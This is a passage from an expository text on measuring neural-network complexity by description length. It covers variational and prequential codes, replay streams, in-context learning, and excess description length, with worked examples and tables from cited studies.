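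Blier and Ollivier suggest that their long codes may come from an overly simple β or imperfect optimization, and that even the exact Bayesian code might be inefficient for networks. They doubt that the prior is to blame, since normal priors of various widths gave similar results. But when He and Lin (2020), in *Continual Learning from the Perspective of Compression*, encoded MNIST images one digit class at a time, they got good codelengths only for priors with a standard deviation close to 0.1. Both findings can be right, since He and Lin encoded images rather than labels, but a single variational codelength should not be read as a property of the network alone.

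In the same paper, encoding the CIFAR-10 labels with a code that never sends the weights took only about half as many bits as the 89 kbits above.

### What redundant weights should cost

The example of the two weights suggests that a good code would use bits only for directions in which changing the weights alters the predictions. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies models like this, in which many settings of the weights produce the same predictions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) uses it to construct a two-part code.

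Alice first decides how far the predictions may deviate from the ones she wants to send. She can then send any setting of the weights whose predictions stay within that tolerance. If these settings fill a fraction V of the space of weights, she can specify one in about log₂(1/V) bits. Solutions whose weights can change a lot with little effect on the predictions therefore have short descriptions. As before, the tolerance should shrink as the number of labels grows, in proportion to 1/n.

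The cost now depends on how fast V shrinks with the tolerance. In a model without redundancy the acceptable region is an ellipsoid, and the formula (d/2) log₂ n returns. In general, the code's excess over the length that the true distribution would give is

λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a term that stays bounded. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the acceptable region shrinks, and the whole number m makes a smaller correction. For two weights without redundancy λ is 1. If only their sum matters it is ½, the same as for a single weight, and in a more degenerate example of the authors' it is ¼.

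For the reduced Inception network, counting weights amounts to setting λ at 825,000. If we consider only the leading term, λ would have to be below about 10,600 for the code to beat the uniform code on CIFAR-10. The theorem doesn't establish whether λ is that small. It holds in the limit of large n and assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly.

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network, so Urdshals and colleagues estimated it by letting the weights wander randomly around their trained values and recording how much the loss rose. They did this for Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at many points during training. They then rounded each model's weights more and more coarsely until its loss rose by 0.5 per token (a word or piece of a word). Models with a larger estimated λ needed finer rounding, and over much of training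 the number of rounding levels needed grew linearly with the estimate (R² of about 0.98).

This striking fit is less conclusive than it looks. Urdshals and colleagues left some checkpoints out of the fits, and both quantities rise during training, so they would be correlated even without a direct connection. The derivation also predicts a linear relation for the logarithm of the number of levels, but the text reports one for the number itself. Urdshals and colleagues warn that the estimates depend on the procedure's settings and may be systematically wrong.

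The experiment also did not produce a codelength. A loss increase of 0.5 lengthens the data part by at least half a bit per token, which Alice would be unlikely to accept for a long text. The results are better evidence about which of two checkpoints is more compressible than about how many bits either one contains.

### Training for a short description

Compressing a network after training can only shorten the description of the solution that training found. The training objective can instead include the description's length. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, did this for small recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and predict the next. They wrote every weight as a fraction and counted the bits of its numerator and denominator. The weight 1/10 takes few bits in this code, while 0.02234,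 which is 1,117/50,000, takes many more despite being smaller. The usual penalties on large weights would favour 0.02234, although its extra digits can store information about the training data.

This count of bits has no gradient, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the best. They started from networks that solved the task perfectly, to see whether each objective would preserve the solution. For strings of correctly matched parentheses, encoding the starting network took 113 bits and encoding the training data took 1,544 bits.

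| Objective | Network (bits) | Training data (bits) | Test loss above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | 113 | 1,544 | 0.1% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 1,140 | 1,479 | 10.7% |

Under the penalty on squared weights, the network grew by 1,027 bits while the encoded data shrank by only 65. Minimizing a two-part code would rule out this change because it increases the total length. Part of this difference arose because the search could add units and connections. When it could change only the weights, the excess test loss under the penalty was 1.2%. In a task with nested sums, minimizing the description length also shortened the researchers' hand-built network from 967 bits to 431, with the same fit.

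Genetic algorithms are impractical for training large networks, and the choice of fractions is as arbitrary as that of any other description language. Shaw and colleagues address both problems for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. They prove that, as a transformer's size and running time grow without limit, there are codes for transformers whose shortest message for any dataset is at most a constant longer than that of the best two-part code. In the proof, most of the transformer's weights act as an interpreter for a program held in a string of adjustable inputs. The length of Alice's message is then the length of the program plus a fixed number of bits for the interpreter. As with the invariance theorem, that constant may be too large to ignore for a dataset of realistic size.

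One of these codes is a variational code whose length gradient descent can minimize. Groups of weights share a prior with several peaks, whose positions and widths are learned, so weights that cluster around a few values take few bits to send. Shaw and colleagues tested it on the odd-number rule from the decision-tree example, using 100,000 strings of up to 20 bits for training and strings of 21 to 40 bits for testing. They trained one transformer from random weights and set the weights of another by translating a short program into them.

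| Starting weights | Objective | Model part (bits) | Data part (bits) | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Set from a program | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

All three networks labelled every training string correctly. The uniform code for the training labels takes 100,000 bits. The second network's message is 28 times that long, while the third's is less than 1% of that length. The model parts of these messages leave out the prior's parameters, which Alice would also have to send. The third network is clearly better by this objective, but gradient descent from random weights did not get close to it.

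The 2.8 million bits are therefore a poor measure of how complex the labels are, since the labels follow a rule that fits in 870 bits. We also can't tell from that figure how complex the second network is. The network fails on longer strings, so it has learned something other than the rule. That could be a complicated function or a fairly simple one that this code describes inefficiently. In a smaller experiment, in which a network had to copy four bits, training from random weights reached 337 bits at best, compared with 99 for weights set by hand. The learned prior in that experiment had collapsed into a single peak, which lengthened the code for every stored bit.

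## How can a code include a network without sending its weights?

Bob needs Alice's network only for its predictions, so he can train one himself on the labels she sends. In the prequential code, also called the online code, he trains on the labels that have already arrived, and the resulting network defines the code for the next ones. Alice runs the same training, so she knows which code Bob will use and never has to send the weights.

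### The procedure

Before Alice looks at the labels, she and Bob agree on an architecture, a training procedure with an explicit stopping rule, and a random seed. They also agree on where to cut the list of n labels into blocks, at positions t₁ < t₂ < … < t_S = n. Blier and Ollivier then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train the network on all the labels sent so far.
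3. Alice sends the next block, using the trained network's probabilities as the code.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until no labels remain.

If p_s is the network trained on the first t_s labels, the codelength is

L_preq = t₁ log₂ K + Σ_{s=1}^{S−1} Σ_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} log₂ 1/p_s(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Bob can decode each block because he already has p_s when the block arrives. His network is the same as Alice's because both run the same computation on the same data. The shared seed fixes the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. After the last block, Bob can train once more on all n labels to obtain the final network. Yang and colleagues remark that Bob ends up with the weights even though every bit of the message encodes a label.

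The procedure yields a valid code without the extra bits that a family of models normally requires. At each step, the network's probabilities for the next label add up to 1. The products of these probabilities therefore add up to 1 over all Kⁿ possible lists of labels, which satisfies Kraft's inequality.

The counting argument therefore applies here too, so the code cannot compress random labels. A lookup table doesn't shorten the message either, because it contains no information about inputs that haven't been added to it. Each new label takes as many bits as in the uniform code, even though the table ends up storing every label correctly. Storing old labels shortens the message only if it improves the predictions for new inputs.

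### Ten symbols by hand

Suppose Alice sends ten binary symbols, nine 1s and one 0, and Bob has no inputs to predict them from. He can learn only how common the 1s are. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple learner that does this. After m symbols, k of them 1s, it gives a probability of (k + 1)/(m + 2) that the next symbol is a 1. If the 0 comes fourth, the message takes the following number of bits.

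| Position | Symbol | Probability given to it | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/5 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 4/6 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 1 | 5/7 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 1 | 6/8 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 1 | 7/9 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 1 | 8/10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 1 | 9/11 | 0.29 |

The probabilities multiply to 1/110, so the total is log₂ 110, or 6.78 bits. The total is the same wherever the 0 appears. An earlier 0 takes fewer bits, but the 1s after it take more.

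Alice could instead send the number of 1s, which has 11 possible values, and then the position of the 0, which has 10. This takes log₂ 11 + log₂ 10 = log₂ 110 bits, the same as before. The two lengths are equal for any number of 1s, so Laplace's rule would have encoded the 30 exceptions among 1,000 labels in the same 200.6 bits as Alice's own method.

If Bob had known from the start that 90% of the symbols are 1s, the message would have taken 4.69 bits, and no other fixed probability would make it shorter. The remaining 2.09 bits are needed because Bob has to learn the proportion as the symbols arrive.

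A learner that used the proportion observed so far would have failed at the fourth symbol. After three 1s, it would give the 0 a probability of zero, which would require an infinitely long codeword. Laplace's rule avoids this problem by starting the count of each symbol at one. Neural networks run a similar risk, because a network trained on a few examples can be far too confident about the next one.

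### The area under the learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's loss on new examples falls as the training set grows. In *When Thoughts Become Memory*, Chlon and Huang (2026) prove that if every order of the examples is equally likely and Alice sends the labels one at a time with the prequential code, the expected number of bits for label j is the expected loss on a new example after training on j − 1 examples. The expected total codelength is therefore the area under the learning curve.

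To give a short code, a network must learn quickly and end up accurate. Two learners can have the same total code length even though one predicts better with little data and the other with a lot. To compare learners at a given dataset size, Chlon and Huang therefore advise using the code length per example at that size rather than the total.

Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) show in *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* that the early part of the learning curve can distinguish networks that perform almost equally well after training. They superimposed three MNIST digits in each image, one red, one green and one blue, and the label was always the red digit. One network received only the red channel, a second received red and green, and a third received all three. After training on 100,000 examples, the three performed so similarly on new images that there was no clear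 reason to prefer any of them. But the prequential code for the red-only network was about 430 bits shorter than the codes for the other two. Most of this difference arose during the first 2,000 or so examples, while the other networks were still learning to ignore the irrelevant digits. The preference for the red-only network held for two other architectures.

The same paper argues that the code avoids a weakness of test sets. Suppose a photo collection contains three copies of every picture and someone sets aside a random tenth for testing. Nearly every test picture then has a copy in the training set, so a lookup table scores almost perfectly. Under the prequential code, the table does no better than the uniform code on the first copy of each picture. But it can predict the second and third copies, so storage alone could reduce its codelength to about a third of the uniform code's.

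### The results of 2018

Blier and Ollivier computed prequential codelengths for the same two sets of labels they had encoded with the variational code. The table gives their results in kbits. The last column is for a variant that switches between models.

| Labels | Uniform | Variational | Prequential | With switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 22.2 | 4.10 | 4.05 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 | 34.6 |

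The best network for MNIST had eight convolutional layers and reached 99.5% test accuracy, and the best for CIFAR-10 had 13 and reached 93.3%. The prequential results showed that the most accurate networks can compress their training labels. Even with far more weights than labels, a network can predict the labels well enough, as they arrive, to send them in about a quarter of the uniform code's length. The variational code had left this in doubt, because it favoured small networks with much lower accuracy on CIFAR-10.

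### Why was this code so much shorter?

Classical theory gave no reason to expect a large difference, because the (d/2) log₂ n formula holds for the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes, up to a bounded term. This result assumes that the data come from the model, that different parameters give different predictions, and that the prequential code uses the best-fitting parameters at each step. Blier and Ollivier note that deep networks usually satisfy none of the assumptions about the model. Their training also stops early and uses dropout, which switches off random units, so it is not designed to find the best-fitting parameters.

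The prequential code likely handles redundant weights more efficiently than the variational code. When only the sum of two weights matters, as in the earlier example, the variational code wastes bits on unneeded precision. In the prequential code, Alice and Bob agree in advance on the starting weights and the training procedure, which determine how the sum divides between the two weights. Bob therefore gets the exact value of each weight without using any bits for that precision.

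He and Lin point out that the exact Bayesian code is a prequential code. It predicts each item by averaging over all settings of the weights, in proportion to how plausible the earlier items make them. The alternative, which they call a plug-in code, predicts with only the best-fitting setting.

In He and Lin's experiment with MNIST images, an approximate Bayesian code at first gave much longer codelengths than the plug-in code, but the gap closed as data accumulated. The codelength was shortest when they removed the prior altogether, which suggests that the prior accounts for part of the extra length on small datasets.

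The gap between the variational and prequential codes on CIFAR-10 is almost 44 kbits. Blier and Ollivier could not say how much of it came from the variational approximation and how much from the Bayesian code being approximated. They suggested that the Bayesian code might start slowly, like some prequential codes.

The comparison also involved different networks. The variational figure comes from a small network, and the prequential figure comes from a much larger one trained with batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the photographs. The same large architecture gave a clearly longer prequential code without these two techniques. Part of the 44-kbit difference may therefore come from better training rather than from the choice of code.

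### Late starts and switching

Large networks can encode labels less efficiently than the uniform code when they have seen few examples. The best CIFAR-10 network needed about 1,000 examples before its codelength per label dropped below the uniform code's 3.32 bits. By then it had used far more bits than the uniform code would have, and its running total dropped below the uniform code's only after about 5,000 examples. At that point the message was 16.6 kbits long, so the first tenth of the labels took more than a third of the final total. The other 45,000 labels took about 0.64 bits each.

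This delay is the catch-up phenomenon, which Tim van Erven, Peter Grünwald and Steven de Rooij analysed in 2012. Their remedy is to switch between models. Alice tries several models on the next block, picks the one that gives the shortest code, and tells Bob which one she picked. She can use the labels to choose because the message includes her choice.

Blier and Ollivier switched between the uniform code, a small convolutional network and two versions of the large one. Naming one of the four for each of 13 blocks takes at most 26 bits, and switching shortened the CIFAR-10 codelength by 10.7 kbits, nearly a quarter of the total. On MNIST, switching made almost no difference.

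A simpler version needs only one network. Alice trains it for up to ten passes over the labels sent so far and tells Bob how many passes to use. She can choose zero, which leaves the network untrained and usually close to the uniform code. This "self-switch" code took 34.9 kbits, 0.3 kbits more than switching between architectures. So most of the extra bits at the start came from training too long on too little data, and stopping earlier avoids them without a second architecture.

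The plain and switching codes can end with the same trained network, yet their total lengths differ by more than 10,000 bits. A long prequential code may therefore show only that the network performs poorly when trained on little data.

### Blocks, order and updates

Alice would get a finer-grained code by sending the labels one at a time, but for CIFAR-10 she would have to train about 50,000 networks, which takes roughly 25,000 times as much computation as training once on the full set. Blier and Ollivier instead doubled the training set at each step, from 10 labels to 40,960. Their 13 training runs together take about 1.6 times as much computation as one full run, if each makes the same number of passes over its data.

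Blocks lengthen the code because a network that encodes a block has not trained on the earlier labels in that block. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) recommends block sizes that grow exponentially, because the loss tends to change with the logarithm of the number of examples, so most of the change happens early. If, for example, the loss per label fell as 1/√t, blocks that double in size would make the code about 21% longer than sending labels one at a time. Forty blocks, growing by a constant factor between 10 and 50,000 labels, would make it about 6% longer. Yang and colleagues use 40 such blocks in their experiments and limit the computation by continuing to train the previous network for each block instead of starting again.

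Updating the network once after each label takes the least computation, and *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines the code this way. The codelength is then the sum of the losses from a single pass of ordinary training, each recorded just before the network trains on that example. But the network learns from each example only once, and small datasets usually need many passes.

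A network's total codelength generally also depends on the order of the data, whereas Laplace's rule gives the same total for every order. Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues (2024) note in *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* that the order can change the codelength substantially. Alice must not choose the order after looking at the labels unless she also includes the choice in the message. If she sorted the images by class, Bob could work out most of the labels from the order alone. A random shuffle from the shared seed avoids this, and averaging over several shuffles reduces the variation due to chance.

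### Replaying old examples

Bornschein and colleagues compared several ways of training the sequence of networks and counted the computation each one needed. The first retrains from random weights at every block boundary, as Blier and Ollivier did. The second continues from the previous weights. The third uses small batches instead of large blocks. It adds the loss on each new batch to the codelength, then trains the network on that batch and a selection of old examples.

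"Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL" proposes "replay streams" for large datasets. Each stream is a pointer that moves through the data in order, starting from the first example. For each new example, the network also trains on one old example from each stream. After t examples, each stream returns to the beginning with probability 1/t, which spreads the replay about evenly over everything sent so far. With 25 to 100 streams, the network trains on old examples dozens of times without keeping them all in memory.

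They also correct the network's confidence as they go, using a method they call forward calibration. A single number, the temperature, makes all of the network's predictions more or less confident. They first add each new batch's codelength to the total, then use the batch to adjust the temperature, and only then train on it. The order matters because a network that has already trained on a batch looks more reliable on it than it will be on the next one.

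Each combination of method and dataset had 250 trials with random settings, or 100 for ImageNet. Replay streams gave the shortest codes over a wide range of amounts of compute. Picking the best of 250 trials uses the labels, so Bob must be told which settings to use, but this takes only 8 bits. A choice among a million settings would take 20.

They give codelengths in natural units, which are converted to kbits here.

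| Labels | Uniform code | Earlier prequential result | Replay streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 166 | 45.3 | 31.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 332 | none cited | 126 |
| ImageNet | 12,800 | 4,790 | 2,780 |

The new method's 30% improvement on CIFAR-10 is relative to the earlier code without switching. Relative to the switching code, which takes 34.6 kbits, the improvement is about 8%. The new method's best CIFAR-10 run also needed less computation than the best conventional training run of the same architecture.

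Some of the gain came from details of the network and its training. On CIFAR-10, a version of the network without the added techniques needed 46.7 kbits. Forward calibration alone reduced this to 45.9. Label smoothing, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain, reduced it to 46.3, and weight standardization, which rescales the weights in each layer, reduced it to 38.1. All three together reduced it to 33.6. The labels were the same each time, so a prequential codelength depends on the learner as well as the data, and a change of 10 kbits doesn't show that anyone found a new regularity in the labels.

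A network trained first on part of a dataset and then on all of it often generalizes worse than one trained on everything from the beginning, even if both parts come from the same source. Others had described this drawback of continuing from old weights as the warm-start problem. On CIFAR-100 with a large computing budget, retraining from random weights gave a shorter code than replay. The network that gives the shortest code also need not be the best one to use afterwards. With one of the two architectures, the replay-trained network had a CIFAR-100 test error of 32.0%, compared with 28.1% after conventional training.

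### Models that learn within one pass

Some networks can learn from examples without changing their weights. A transformer that reads a series of inputs and labels can use the earlier pairs to predict the next label, which is called in-context learning. Elmoznino and colleagues explain that during in-context learning, the weights act as the learning algorithm and the internal activations take the place of the trained model.

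This makes the prequential code easy to compute. The transformer reads the whole series once and gives a probability p for every label based only on what came before it. The sum of log₂(1/p) over the labels is the codelength with one label per block, and no retraining is needed. This sum is also the loss used to train such models. Chlon and Huang checked the connection with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The terms from single passes agreed with separately measured learning curves to within two standard errors, and the sums differed by at most 1.5%.

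Alice and Bob must now share a trained transformer before they begin. Elmoznino and colleagues point out that a complete description of the data must include the length of the learning algorithm. A short training program adds little, but a transformer's weights can take up far more space than the labels. Under MDL, Alice and Bob can agree on the transformer beforehand, provided that its training did not involve the labels. The codelength then measures what the labels add to what the transformer already learned from other data.

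To test how well such learners compress, Elmoznino and colleagues trained small transformers on families of artificial tasks, including one based on the game Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden eight-digit code from partial information about random guesses. Using the same architecture, they compared training the model to predict the label of a new example, as the prequential code does, with training it to predict the label of an example already in the context. With few examples, the first objective led to better predictions on new data in every task. The second produced overly complicated fits, as ordinary training can when it only minimizes the training loss. With many examples, the difference disappeared.

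They also trained an ordinary network by gradient descent on each task separately. This network needed more examples than the in-context learner but eventually caught up, and on Mastermind it did better. A single pass through a transformer allows only a fixed amount of computation, while gradient descent can continue as long as needed. The in-context code is therefore efficient early in the learning curve, where large networks trained from random weights are least efficient, but it can fall behind later.

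In-context learning also depends on how familiar the task is. GPT-4, a much larger language model from 2023, received a description of the Mastermind task and examples, but it compressed the answers worse than the small transformer trained on such games, and even worse than a baseline that only counted how often each answer had occurred.

Combining both kinds of learning can work better than using either alone. In *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning*, Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki (2024) gave a transformer access to several hundred recent examples while gradient descent with replay streams kept updating its weights. They tested it on 37 million photographs in chronological order, and the task was to predict the place each photo showed. With fixed image features from an existing network, its average accuracy was 59%, compared with about 38% for replay streams alone. It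 reached 19% without access to the recent examples and 18% without the images. They trained the model to minimize the cumulative loss, which is the prequential codelength, though these results are accuracies. When data has a natural order, a code can thus exploit regularities in the sequence as well as the relation between a photo and its label, but a random shuffle would destroy the regularities in the sequence.

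### Sending only what the network needs

The prequential code has to transmit the actual labels, including details that no network could predict. If Bob only needs a network like Alice's, other training data would work just as well. *Requential Coding* (2026) uses this freedom to encode a model. Alice has a second network, the teacher, which generates training examples for the student network that she and Bob share. It doesn't matter which example Bob receives, as long as it is a fair draw from the teacher's distribution. If Alice and Bob share random numbers, sending such a draw takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits plus a small overhead, so an example takes almost no bits when the two networks already agree.

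Bob's decoding takes little longer than ordinary training. Alice's search for suitable examples is much slower, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of examples she sends at once. Computing only the length of the message doesn't require this search, and took 2.33 times as long as training for a language model with 104 million weights.

Finzi and colleagues show that the prequential estimate of a model's length, which is the codelength minus the final network's loss, approximates a requential code whose teacher never changes. A fixed teacher is usually inefficient because its examples are at first far from what the student would predict. A changing teacher can stay slightly ahead of the student throughout training. In their experiments, the prequential estimate was typically several times the requential one.

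## How many of the bits are learned structure and how many are stored data?

Alice can directly measure the length of the model part of a two-part message, but a prequential code has no model part because every bit encodes a label. To estimate how many bits went into Bob's final network, we can take the total length of the prequential code and subtract the number of bits needed to encode the same labels if Bob had started with that network.

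For the ten binary symbols encoded by hand, the subtraction leaves the 2.09 bits that Bob needed to learn the proportion of 1s. Unlike a single proportion, a neural network can also store individual symbols, such as which one came fourth. Its loss may be close to zero on its training labels and high on new ones, so the result depends on which loss we subtract.

### Three baselines

Let ℓ_train be the final network's average loss on its n training labels, in bits, and ℓ_test its average loss on new examples from the same source. Let ℓ_best be the lowest average loss on new examples that any setting of the weights can reach. Researchers have used all three as baselines:

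prequential regret = L_preq − n ℓ_train

excess description length (EDL) = L_preq − n ℓ_test

surplus description length (SDL) = L_preq − n ℓ_best

Yang and colleagues use the prequential regret, which needs no data beyond the training set. It measures everything the final network retains about the labels, useful or not. They assume in their theorems that the regret is never negative, because the final network has trained on all the labels and should fit them at least as well as earlier networks predicted them. Three of the 99 networks they trained on CIFAR-100 had negative regret. These were small networks trained with such a strong penalty on large weights that they classified less than a quarter of their training images correctly.

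Whitney and colleagues introduced SDL in 2021 to compare representations. It measures how much longer the message is than it would be with the best possible network, whose expected loss is ℓ_best. For real data ℓ_best is unknown, because nobody knows how much of a label like "cat" or "dog" is unpredictable from the photograph. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, by Donoway, Joren and colleagues, therefore defines EDL using the measured test loss instead. No network has an expected loss below ℓ_best, so EDL is at most as large as SDL, apart from sampling error, and the two agree when training finds a nearly optimal network.

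If we subtract EDL from the regret, the prequential codelength cancels:

regret − EDL = n (ℓ_test − ℓ_train).

The gap between test and training loss, added up over all the labels, measures the information a network has stored about its training labels that does not help it predict new ones. We can compute this gap without the prequential code, but we need the code to find out how many bits of information do generalize.

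### Three networks

Suppose three networks each train on 10,000 labels from ten equally common classes, which the uniform code encodes in 33,200 bits. The first network's labels are random. The second network's labels follow a rule exactly, and the prequential code uses 2,500 bits before the network has learned the rule. The third network's labels follow the same rule, except that we replace a tenth of them with random draws from the ten classes.

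All three networks end up fitting every training label with near certainty. We assume their predictions on new inputs are calibrated, meaning that events they give a probability of 0.9 happen 90% of the time. We also assume the noise does not slow down learning the rule. All figures are in bits.

| Training labels | Prequential codelength | Loss on training labels | Loss on 10,000 new labels | Regret | EDL |
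|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33,200 | 0 | 33,200 | 33,200 | 0 |
| Rule | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Rule with noise | 9,700 | 0 | 7,200 | 9,700 | 2,500 |

A random draw matches the rule's label one time in ten, so 91% of the noisy labels still follow the rule, and each of the other nine classes appears 1% of the time. Even a network that has learned the rule and the noise rate exactly needs an average of 0.72 bits per label, or 7,200 bits for 10,000 labels.

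A two-part code would use the same 7,200 bits for the exceptions. About 900 labels break the rule, and Alice needs about 4,400 bits to identify them and another 2,900 to specify which of the nine other classes each belongs to. The shortest model part would contain only the rule, so EDL recovers the length of the model part in this example. The network has also memorized the exceptions, and the regret includes both the rule and the exceptions.

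These figures are averages, and individual measurements would vary around them. In the noisy case, the loss is 0.14 bits for a label that follows the rule and 6.64 bits for any other, so its standard deviation is about 1.9 bits. With 10,000 test labels, the term n ℓ_test has an uncertainty of about 190 bits, and random variation in the training labels contributes an equal uncertainty. Combined, they give the EDL a standard error of about 260 bits. With only 1,000 test labels, the standard error would be about 620 bits, a quarter of the EDL itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend reporting these uncertainties, particularly for small datasets.

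### Does memorizing random labels leave EDL at zero?

The table gives an EDL of zero for random labels, and Donoway and colleagues state this as a general result. Part of their argument is a theorem that EDL cannot be negative on average. As with the area under the learning curve, the expected cost of label i is the current network's expected loss on new data, ℓ_{i−1}, so

expected EDL = (ℓ₀ − ℓ_test) + (ℓ₁ − ℓ_test) + … + (ℓ_{n−1} − ℓ_test),

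where ℓ_test now stands for the final network's expected loss. If no training step ever raises the expected loss on new data, the final network is at least as good as every earlier one, and no term in the sum is negative. The theorem's condition is a little weaker, since it only requires each step not to raise the loss on average. The sum shows that less would be enough: the final loss must not exceed the average of the earlier ones.

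The condition is plausible during the first pass over the data, because every example is new to the network and a small gradient step tends to lower the expected loss. On later passes, the network has already seen the examples and may start to fit patterns particular to them. Donoway and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail if training continues far beyond the point of lowest test loss, or if an algorithm memorizes at the expense of generalization. Memorizing random labels is an example of the second case.

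For random labels, the lowest possible expected loss on new inputs is log₂ K bits, and only uniform predictions reach it. A lookup table predicts uniformly on any input it hasn't stored, so it can memorize all 10,000 labels and still have an EDL of zero. A trained network may instead make confident predictions on new inputs. If it always gives one of ten classes a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally among the other nine, it will be right 10% of the time, which is chance level, but its expected loss will be 5.86 bits per label instead of 3.32.

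The effect on EDL depends on whether the earlier networks, which determined the prequential code, were equally overconfident. In every row below, the final network has memorized the same 10,000 random labels.

| Earlier networks on new inputs | Final network on new inputs | Regret | EDL | SDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Uniform | 33,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | Overconfident | 33,200 | −25,400 | 0 |
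| Overconfident | Overconfident | 58,600 | 0 | 25,400 |
| Overconfident | Uniform | 58,600 | 25,400 | 25,400 |

EDL can be strongly negative under Donoway and colleagues' definition. They take the codelength from the first pass over the data, before the network has memorized much, and the test loss from the end of training, which may be many passes later. In the block code, the networks train to completion at every stage, so they are more likely to be overconfident throughout. The EDL is then close to zero again, but the regret rises to 58,600 bits, which is more than a network can have stored about the labels, since they contain only 33,200 bits.

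The row with a positive EDL contradicts another of their statements, that a substantially positive EDL implies learnable structure in the data. Training improved the network's predictions on new inputs only by removing unfounded confidence. Their proof allows for this, since it bounds the EDL only by ε, the amount by which the prequential code is longer than the uniform code. They then assume that ε is close to zero for well-behaved models.

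Overconfidence can also hide a rule that the network has learned. Suppose the network trained on the rule with noise now gives the rule's answer a probability of 0.999 on new inputs, although only 91% of the labels follow the rule. Its test loss rises from 0.72 to 1.18 bits per label. If the earlier networks were calibrated, the EDL falls from 2,500 to −2,100 bits, even though the network has still learned the entire rule. The difference between regret and EDL grows to 11,800 bits, but the network has stored only 7,200 bits of noise. The identity always holds, but its right-hand side equals the amount of stored noise only if the network is calibrated on new inputs.

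One remedy in this example is to adjust the network's temperature, as forward calibration does, but using labels from outside the training and test sets. This would bring the test loss back to 0.72 bits. Stopping training at the lowest test loss also helps, and Donoway and colleagues recommend it for estimating how much a model can learn from a dataset. But a network that stops early may never memorize the labels, so its EDL doesn't measure the effect of memorizing them. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to nearly zero when they randomly permuted the labels, which supports the measure as they use it.

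### How much can a single label contribute?

A binary label can take more than one bit to send. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and on a certain input 1,023 of them predict 0 and one predicts 1. If the label is 1, the learner had given it a probability of 1/1,024, so sending it takes 10 bits. The learner then knows which rule is correct and has no further losses, so its EDL after a single label is 10 bits.

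Donoway and colleagues call this hypothesis collapse. When a label surprises the learner, it can contribute more than the limit they give of log₂ K bits, which would be 1 bit in this example. Their limit holds when the learner's predictions are spread evenly over the classes. Surprises are rare for a learner whose beliefs are sound. This one has a chance of 1 in 1,024, so the label for that input takes only 0.011 bits on average. A binary label can never give more than one bit of information about the rule on average, although they suggest that it can.

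The same toy model shows how a large improvement can come with a tiny EDL. A language model may be able to answer "What is 2 + 2?" with either "4" or "a simple addition problem", but have no information about which kind of answer the user wants. If it gives both equal probability, the first label takes one bit to encode and shows which kind is wanted. The model then saves one bit on each of the next 10,000 labels, but the EDL is still one bit.

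EDL divided by n is the average loss of the networks during training minus the loss of the final network, so it does not measure total improvement. In the table of three networks, learning the clean rule lowers the loss from 3.32 bits per label to zero, but the EDL is only 0.25 bits per label because the network learns the rule early in the run.

### When a lookup table generalizes

Many tasks consist of separate pieces that a learner has to pick up one by one. Donoway and colleagues model such a task as a collection of concepts, each of which the learner knows perfectly after one example. Suppose there are 1,000 concepts, each with a fixed label chosen at random from ten classes, and each training example shows one concept at random. Encoding the label takes 3.32 bits the first time a concept appears and none after that.

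After n examples, the chance that a given concept has not yet appeared is about e^(−n/1000). The expected prequential codelength is 3,320 bits times the share of concepts that have appeared, and the test loss is 3.32 bits times the share that haven't. The training loss is zero, so the regret equals the codelength.

| Examples | Regret | EDL | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 320 | 16 | 0.16 |
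| 1,000 | 2,100 | 880 | 0.88 |
| 1,790 | 2,770 | 1,770 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 3,300 | 3,190 | 0.64 |
| 10,000 | 3,320 | 3,320 | 0.33 |

After 100 examples, the learner has stored 320 bits, but hardly any of them help with a new example, which usually shows a concept the learner hasn't seen. EDL grows with the square of the number of examples at first, then levels off when nearly all the concepts have appeared. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 examples per concept, long before the learner has seen every concept, which takes about 7,500 examples on average.

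This learner is a lookup table. The labels of the 1,000 concepts follow no rule, so knowing 999 of them gives no information about the last. With enough data, EDL still counts every stored label as learned, because the test examples show the same concepts as the training examples. Donoway and colleagues accept this, writing that a high EDL may come from memorization or pattern matching as well as from understanding. EDL can separate stored data that are useless on new examples from everything else, but it can't distinguish a useful table from a rule if both improve the predictions equally quickly.

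A rule that applies only to rare inputs behaves similarly. If it saves one bit on 1% of inputs, it lowers the test loss by only 0.01 bits per label, which is easy to miss in a measurement. But if a network needs 100 bits to learn the rule, the total EDL will eventually include all of them, though this takes more labels when the inputs are rarer.

### Eliciting and teaching

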